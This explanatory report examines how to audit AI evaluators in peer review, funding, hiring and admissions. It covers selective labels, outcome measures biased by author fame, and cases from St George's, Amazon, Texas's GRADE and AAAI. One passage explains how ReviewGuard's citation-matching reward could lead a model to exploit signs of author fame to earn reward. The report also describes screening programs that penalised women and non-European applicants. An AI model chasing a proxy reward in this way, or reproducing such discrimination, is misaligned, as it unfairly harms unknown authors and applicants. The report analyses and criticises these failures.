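The cleanest check is to admit some cases at random. Suppose a funder rejects 1,000 applications and then funds 50 of them by lottery. If 15 succeed, the funder can estimate that about 30% of all the rejected projects would have succeeded, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The winners get the same money as other grant holders, so their results are comparable. But if 25 winners have high status and 25 have low status, the margin of error for the difference between their success rates is about 25 points. The funder might learn from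 the lottery that it rejects a lot of good work, but it would need years of lotteries to measure a moderate status bias among the rejected applications. It could learn more from the same number of grants by reserving them for applications on which the panel and the evaluator disagree.

The second remedy uses differences in leniency between gatekeepers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) developed it for cases that reach decision-makers more or less at random. Suppose two editors each receive 100 similar papers. The lenient editor accepts 50 and the strict one accepts 30. The evaluator discards the 20 papers it rates lowest among the lenient editor's 50, leaving 30 with known outcomes. If 6 of those turn out to be wrong, compared with 9 of the strict editor's 30, the evaluator chose better than the strict editor.

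*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applies this reasoning to judges in New York City, who decide which defendants to release before trial. Only released defendants can miss a court date or commit another crime in the meantime, and some judges release far more people than others. The researchers estimated that a model could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. They also warned that judges may care about things the model doesn't predict, a warning that applies at least as much to editors.

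This method shows how well an evaluator chooses which of a lenient editor's accepted papers to reject. It can't show whether the evaluator would find good work that even the lenient editor rejected, so if every editor turns away unknown authors, the method provides no evidence about their papers. Journals also tend to assign papers by subject, so a lenient editor in one subject and a strict editor in another don't see similar papers.

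The third remedy is to follow rejected papers to other journals, as Siler and colleagues did in medicine. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for machine-learning conferences. They compared the titles and abstracts of 10,253 rejected papers with a large database and found later published versions of 2,365. The other 77% had no outcome, either because they were never published or because they had changed too much to match. Authors who try again after a rejection probably differ from those who give up. The published version may also be better than the rejected one, and the new venue affects how many people read it.

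### How much each outcome depends on fame

Even with outcomes for every paper, an audit can mislead if the second outcome has the same bias as the label. The main danger is the author's visibility, since people are more likely to read, discuss and nominate work by someone they have heard of. The table shows the likely direction of the error for five candidate second outcomes.

| Second outcome | How visibility affects it | Likely error |
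|---|---|---|
| Citations | Researchers read and trust well-known authors more | Flatters high-status authors |
| Awards | Nominators must know of the work, and panels see earlier awards | Flatters high-status authors, probably most of all |
| Replication | Famous findings attract more attempts | Small if auditors choose the papers at random |
| Detected errors | Readers check famous papers more closely | Makes high-status authors look worse |
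| Blinded re-rating | Experts may recognise the author | Small, but flatters high-status authors |

Citations are a popular check because they are easy to collect and available for almost every paper, but the study of Howard Hughes appointments showed that an author's new honour can raise a paper's citation count. Awards are a worse check because they are themselves gatekeeping decisions.

Once somebody decides to attempt a replication, its result depends much less on fame. But *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) describes other problems with using replication. Researchers disagree about what counts as success. A real effect can fail to replicate if the study is too small. False findings can also replicate repeatedly if every attempt shares the same measurement error. In machine learning, for example, a method may beat its rivals every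 time because the test questions leaked into its training data. Replication also doesn't show whether a finding was worth having, so it suits a journal that wants reliable results better than one that wants important ones.

Counts of detected errors can be unfair to famous authors. If 10% of papers contain a serious error regardless of who wrote them, and readers properly check half of the famous authors' papers but only a tenth of everyone else's, they will find errors in 5% of the former and 1% of the latter. Checking every paper equally would solve this. AI reviewers could do that at reasonable cost, but auditors would need to know which errors the AI reviewers miss. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 planted errors for this purpose. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and error counts don't measure how interesting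 a paper is.

Blinded re-rating comes closest to measuring target quality, because the auditor can ask experts about exactly the property the evaluator should judge. It has the same drawbacks as relabelling a record with blinded experts, but it is probably the best choice for a few hundred papers near the cutoff.

A biased outcome can still be useful if the auditor knows the direction of the bias. Suppose low-status authors' papers get more citations than high-status authors' papers with the same evaluator score. Citations tend to favour high-status authors, so this is strong evidence that the evaluator underrates low-status authors. If the two groups get equal citations, the auditor has learned little, because the scores and the citations may both be biased towards the same authors. Equal costs at equal scores were misleading in the same way in the health audit.

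### Agreement with another biased measure

Suppose a pool has four equally sized groups of papers. Good papers by high-status authors get 50 citations each, weak papers by high-status authors 30, good papers by low-status authors 20, and weak papers by low-status authors 10. An evaluator that judges quality perfectly and ignores status will pick the more cited paper in 67% of pairs from different groups, if it guesses whenever it rates two papers equally. Under the same rule, an evaluator that uses only status will pick the more cited paper in 83% of those pairs, so it scores higher on citations even though it can't recognise good work.

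ReviewGuard's developers rewarded their evaluator for giving ratings that matched citation counts. They first trained a small open model on conference reviews, then used reinforcement learning on accepted papers. The target rating for each paper was its citation count divided by five, up to a maximum of 10. The reward started at 10 and fell by 1.8 for each point between the model's rating and the target. The model received a bonus of 4 if it gave at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. For a paper with 200 citations, a rating of 8 gets a reward of 10.4 and a rating of 6 gets 2.8.

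On the 1,000 most cited of the rejected papers, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.776 with later citations, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers' ratings. Rasool and colleagues conclude that the model can find valuable work that reviewers underrate. One of their examples is MMBench, a set of tests for models that read images. Reviewers gave it an average rating of 5.25, ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it later had 1,618 citations.

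The headline figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The correlation was 0.612 on all 2,365 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. The comparison also puts the reviewers at a disadvantage, because it includes only papers that the conferences rejected, few of which could have had high ratings. The researchers count a highly cited paper as "rescued" if it is rated 7 or more. ReviewGuard rescued 10.2% of the most cited papers, and the reviewers rescued 1.8%. But ReviewGuard rated all 1,000 papers almost a point higher on average than the reviewers did, which accounts for some of the rescues, and it still missed about nine-tenths of the most cited papers. For accepted papers, the study reports correlations of both 0.427 and 0.776 without explaining the difference.

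More importantly, the reward can teach the model to favour famous authors. Suppose two papers are equally good, but one gets 25 citations because its author is well known and the other gets 15. Their target ratings are 5 and 3. If anything in the text lets the model distinguish well-known authors from unknown ones, it will earn the most reward by rating the two papers two points apart. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that citations are biased and that misuse could reinforce the bias, but their main results don't compare famous authors with unknown ones. The high correlation therefore can't show whether the model learned to recognise good work or work from famous groups. The same is true of the evaluator that Tong and colleagues trained on citations.

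*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found a similar pattern in models not trained on citations. Nine open models reviewed papers from OpenReview, a website that publishes conference reviews. Their scores correlated only weakly with the human reviewers' scores, at no more than about 0.15. But the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.21 with citations after five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. The researchers suggest that models may detect signs of merit that reviewers miss.

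Both correlations are very weak. The model's scores account for about 4% of the variation in citations and the reviewers' scores for 2%. A later experiment on the same set of papers included matched results from this model for only 339 papers, and in a sample that size the difference between 0.21 and 0.14 could easily be chance. A paper with five years of citations was also years old when developers trained these models, so the training data may have included evidence of its success. Akella and colleagues acknowledge that the models might be responding to popular topics and that citation measures have known biases.

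They also compared the scores with a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work but not the earlier research it built on. Both humans and models tended to give disruptive papers lower scores, but the correlation was stronger for gpt-oss-120b (−0.21) than for human reviewers (−0.09). The model therefore looks better than the reviewers when judged by citations and worse when judged by disruption, so an auditor who used only one of these measures would have missed the conflict.

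### Who chooses the target

Hullman argues that no choice of this kind is neutral. Scientific quality has many parts, and the signals people use in its place can conflict. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the older one but at first less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have rejected it. Authors will also put more effort into any signal that an AI reviewer rewards, and less into things that nobody measures. Hullman therefore wants developers to treat an AI review tool as a policy that people can contest, and to state the assumptions behind it.

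Hullman accepts using AI to find plagiarism, invented citations and missing code, because a paper that fails these checks isn't what it claims to be. But Hullman objects to ranking or rejecting papers by signals such as replicability or preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) as if they measured scientific value. Hullman found 23 recent papers that connect signals a machine can detect with research quality, and observes that this literature often blurs the difference.

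One of Hullman's calculations shows that a signal's usefulness depends on the exact target. It used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to assess two signals, whether a result was statistically significant and whether an exact replication succeeded. Both signals helped to identify studies with a strong effect relative to the noise, but neither improved decisions about whether the reported direction of an effect was correct. An editor who wanted "credible" results would have to specify which of these they meant before anyone could judge whether the signals were useful.

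Some researchers want to ban AI reviewers until developers can show that authors can't game them. Hullman replies that no AI reviewer can meet that standard, because authors can learn to satisfy any fixed set of signals. Leaving the final decision to people doesn't solve the problem either, since reviewers rely too heavily on whatever a tool shows them. The doctors in the health study are a fairly good example, since their choices differed little from the algorithm's. Hullman adds in a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), that the most a community can do is make its assumptions concrete enough to debate.

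A funder using an evaluator trained on gatekeeping records could publish a short statement explaining that it wants the most promising ideas regardless of who proposes them, that it uses past panel scores as a proxy, and that the evaluator only decides which applications get a full review. The funder would then list the ways this could fail, for example if past panels favoured famous universities or if applicants learned to copy the style of past winners.

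The health algorithm's manufacturer could have defended its label too, because the programme existed partly to save money. The algorithm had little racial bias as a predictor of cost but a lot as a predictor of illness, and no statistical test can decide which one the programme should target. A journal that wants to be widely read can also reasonably choose citations as its target and accept that famous authors attract readers. The target is a policy decision, but some proxies are easier to defend than others. If a funder says it wants good ideas from anyone, people who disagree with that policy can still use evidence to settle whether citations depend on fame.

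## Evaluators used in hiring, admissions and peer review

### A program that copied its selectors

In the 1970s, staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London read written applications to decide whom to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied how he and his colleagues made these choices and wrote a computer program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and make selection more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he finished the program in 1979 and tested it on that year's applicants alongside human assessors. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reported a correlation of 90 to 95% between the program's grades and the selection panel's. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial selection.

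The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and women lost three points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum's account of the later inquiry.

In November 1986, a lecturer named Joe Collier saw the program running in an administrator's office and asked the administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that the score went from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the man would have got an interview and the woman would have been rejected. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two reported penalties, which makes the account more credible, although Collier wrote it 34 years later.

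Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, informed the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. Many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew had failed to report the bias. The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

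Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already there. Franglen's test could not have revealed this bias, because a fair program could also have passed. IEEE Spectrum describes the 90 to 95% as a rate of agreement. If that is right, suppose a second program chose as the panel did but ignored names and sex. It would interview the 60 wronged applicants and drop 60 others to make room, so it would still agree with the panel on 1,880 of 2,000 applicants, or 94%.

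Comparing St George's with other schools would also have been misleading, because it looked better than most of them. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

Franglen had written the rules himself, so investigators could find the penalties in the program. A fine-tuned language model has no line of code that subtracts 15 points, but anyone with access to it can still repeat Collier's test.

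### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon's résumé tool is better known than the St George's program but much less well documented. Most of the public account comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five anonymous sources. They said that a team in Edinburgh started work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon removed the effect of particular terms but could not be sure that the models wouldn't use other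 terms to the same effect. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

The case is thin evidence that a model will copy an employer's bias, though people often cite it as proof. Dastin reports that the résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men, but doesn't say which outcome the models learned to predict. If they learned to predict past hiring decisions, they may have copied recruiters' preferences. They could also have done badly because they had few women to learn from, or because they lacked relevant information, as Islev and colleagues suggest. The anonymous sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random, so it probably didn't copy anyone's judgment well.

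### Doctoral admissions at Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE to help select doctoral students. Its creators, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), trained a fairly simple statistical model on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 to predict whether the committee would admit each applicant.

The model received information about prestige in two forms. Faculty members sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other", and the model also received the log odds of admission for past applicants from the same university. If the committee had admitted 12 of 40 applicants from one university and 2 of 40 from another, the log odds would be about −0.8 and −2.9. This number became one of the model's most heavily weighted inputs, so an applicant from the second university would start well behind because of how the committee had treated earlier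 applicants. The first university may have prepared its students better, but the admissions record alone can't show how much of the difference that explains.

In 2013, GRADE scored 588 new applicants. Reviewers had to read only the middle 148 files in full. They could quickly check the 27 at the top and the 413 at the bottom, and if they agreed with the score, they didn't have to enter their own. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours, compared with 549 under the old process.

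GRADE's predictions matched 87.1% of the committee's decisions, but a rule that rejected everyone would have matched 84.4%. The reviewers had also seen GRADE's scores before the committee decided, so some of the agreement may have come from reviewers deferring to the scores.

When the researchers included each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin as inputs, the model gave them no weight. The researchers concluded that the committee had decided on academic merit. The result is some evidence that the committee treated men and women with similar files alike. But the training method penalised every input the model used, and the model kept only 58 of 427 inputs, so it could have dropped a small effect. Other inputs could also have carried a bias, for example if the committee had undervalued women's colleges. The result is not evidence against prestige bias, because the model relied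 heavily on the applicant's university.

The department used GRADE until 2019. Inside Higher Ed reports that at least one person, and sometimes only one, still looked at every application, and that the university apparently never audited how scores differed between demographic groups. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) quotes two different explanations for dropping the system. A tweet from the department mentioned the potential to encode bias, while a university spokesperson said the system had become hard to maintain. Waters and Miikkulainen compared the scores only with the committee's judgments, so their results can't show whether GRADE turned away people who would have done well.

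### Algorithms that chose better than recruiters

In two studies of hiring, algorithms did better than people. The algorithms in both studies learned from what happened after the first selection, not only from who was selected.

In a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers, Cowgill tested the theory that a model can correct recruiters' biases if their choices are noisy enough. The company trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the algorithm overrode experienced screeners' decisions at random, so some applicants the screeners would have rejected got interviews.

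Candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came mainly from people with few conventional advantages, such as graduates of non-elite colleges and candidates without an employee referral. The gains were largest for candidates whom screeners usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts.

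The interviews were face to face, so interviewers may have had biases of their own. The productivity results are important because they don't depend on the interviewers' opinions.

Cowgill also found that an algorithm's weights can give a wrong impression of its effects. An algorithm that penalises inexperienced applicants may still get more of them interviews than human screeners would, if the screeners penalise them more. Similarly, an identity swap can show that an evaluator marks down unknown authors, but a journal deciding whether to adopt the evaluator also needs to know how much its own editors mark them down.

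Li and colleagues' *Hiring as Exploration* compares a Fortune 500 company's recruiters with two models, using past applications for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The standard model predicted which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them. It started with interview results only for applicants the recruiters had chosen, though it did not imitate those choices.

The second model explores by giving extra credit for uncertainty. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted 20% chance of being hired. The margin of error is 3 points for the first, because the company has interviewed hundreds of similar people, and 15 points for the second, because it has interviewed few. The exploring model ranks applicants by the top of each range, so it picks the second applicant, at 35%, over the first, at 23%. The result of that interview then improves the model's predictions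 about similar people.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models also selected more women than the recruiters did. The standard model's choices led to more than three times as many hires per interview as the recruiters' choices, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected by more than half. Per 100 interviews, the exploration model's choices led to about five fewer hires than the standard model's but included about 20 more Black or Hispanic applicants.

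The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how the applicants without interviews would have done. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' chances from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This would be misleading if the recruiters had picked people for good reasons that the résumés didn't show. But recruiters did not meet applicants at this stage. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones, so the recruiters don't seem to have been detecting strengths that the résumés didn't show.

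It is less clear whether the results apply to journals and funders. The study measured race and sex, not the rank of an applicant's university. Being hired also depends on the company's interviewers, although limited data on job performance and promotions agreed with the hiring results. A company learns the result of an interview within weeks, while a journal that accepts an unfamiliar kind of paper might wait years to find out whether its findings hold up.

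### AI reviews at a conference and a university

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI reviews that AAAI added to the human reviews of every paper in full review at its 2026 conference. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper.

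To test the system, the researchers planted 783 errors in published papers. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. They also surveyed authors and committee members, who gave 5,834 responses rating reviews from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, but respondents thought they overemphasised minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI poorly judged novelty and significance, which matter a great deal when a conference has to choose between sound papers.

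Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said an AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% disagreed. Responses were voluntary, and people may not notice when something influences them.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The study used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve drafts before submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and the academics rated most of them highly. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, anonymised, under the same instructions.

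*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that another AI model, GPT-5.5, preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the margin of error is about 70% to 95%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the preference. The AI reviews also made about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reviews did.

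### Why a better review can still end in a biased verdict

Neither project tested for status bias. The papers were anonymous, so the models saw no author line, and neither project checked whether papers that looked as if they came from famous groups got better treatment. Reviewers at the Harvard service were instructed not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, and Turner notes that the results don't cover the decision to publish.

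A reviewer can describe a paper accurately and still weigh its faults unfairly. Suppose two papers each have a clever design and a small sample, and their reviewers correctly note both features. One reviewer decides that the design makes up for the small sample and gives the paper a 7, while the other decides that the sample is too small and gives the paper a 5. If reviewers regularly reach the first conclusion about papers in the style of leading laboratories, their verdicts are biased even though every factual claim is true.

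The text of a review can also be biased and still pass a quality test. Suppose every paper contains eight errors. An AI reviewer finds all eight when the author is unknown but only five when the author is famous, while human reviewers find three in either case. The AI review is better every time, and all its claims are correct. An editor who compares the AI and human reviews of a single paper can't see that the AI examined some authors' work more closely than others'. To detect this, researchers would have to plant the same errors in papers under different names, as Alharbi did, or in papers with different status cues in the text.

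Better reviews might also reduce bias. If editors rely on an author's name when a paper is hard to judge, a clear account of its strengths and errors should help them rely on the name less. AAAI could test this by giving AI reviews to a random half of its papers and checking whether well-known authors have a smaller advantage in that half.

### When decisions become training data

Ho and colleagues found that training on AI-written reviews narrows a model's ratings. An evaluator's decisions can also affect its successors, because each acceptance or rejection may become a label in the records used to train them.

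Waters and Miikkulainen expected GRADE to improve as the committee's decisions added to its training data each year. But for most files, a reviewer had only checked the model's score, and the committee then ranked the files by that score. In the database, a rejection made this way would look the same as one made after two people had independently read the whole file. It is unclear whether the department ever retrained GRADE on these decisions. Inside Higher Ed quotes a critic who thought the department had used the 2013 model throughout, and the university declined to answer a question from The Register that touched on retraining.

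In this kind of loop, accuracy can rise even if judgment doesn't improve. Suppose a model disagrees with a committee about 13% of applicants. The committee then starts seeing the model's scores and adopts the model's decision in four out of ten of those cases. Measured accuracy rises from 87% to about 92%, although the model hasn't changed.

Deference of this kind may be common. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* also reports the researchers' conclusion that seeing biased recommendations changed people's idea of a qualified candidate. If that change lasts, recruiters could carry some of the bias into decisions they make without the tool. Screeners in Cowgill's experiment also deferred to the algorithm when they knew its judgment, though its judgments were usually better than theirs. AAAI's reviewers changed their minds less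 often, perhaps because the AI reviews contained no verdict to follow.

A loop can also erase information in the original record. In the four-group pool, the human panel accepted some work from every group, but a model with places for only a quarter of the pool accepted only the good high-status work, and all of it. A second model trained entirely on the first model's decisions can't distinguish good low-status work from weak work, because the other three groups all have an acceptance rate of 0%. If the funder then doubles its budget, the first model would give the extra places to good low-status work, but the second would have to fill them at random from those three groups, so only a third of the good low-status work would get in.

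Later outcomes can correct some of these mistakes. If an employer's model overrates graduates of elite colleges, some of them will fail their interviews, and the next model can learn from those failures. But if it underrates graduates of ordinary colleges and never selects them, there are no interview results to reveal the mistake. The exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* addresses this by seeking out such applicants, and a funder could do the same with a few grants awarded by lottery. A model trained only on acceptances or journal tiers can't correct either mistake, because its labels record the decision and not how the work turned out.

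Institutions could also keep part of the record free of the evaluator's influence. Suppose a journal with 2,000 submissions a year has editors decide a random 200 without seeing the evaluator's score. The evaluator's developers could train the next version on those decisions, or compare them with the other decisions to measure how much editors defer to the score. With about two years of data, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in agreement between editors and the evaluator from 87% when the score is hidden to 92% when it is shown. The editors' biases would remain in the 200 decisions, but the evaluator could not have added to them. AAAI-26 can't make this comparison with its records, because every paper in full review received an AI review.
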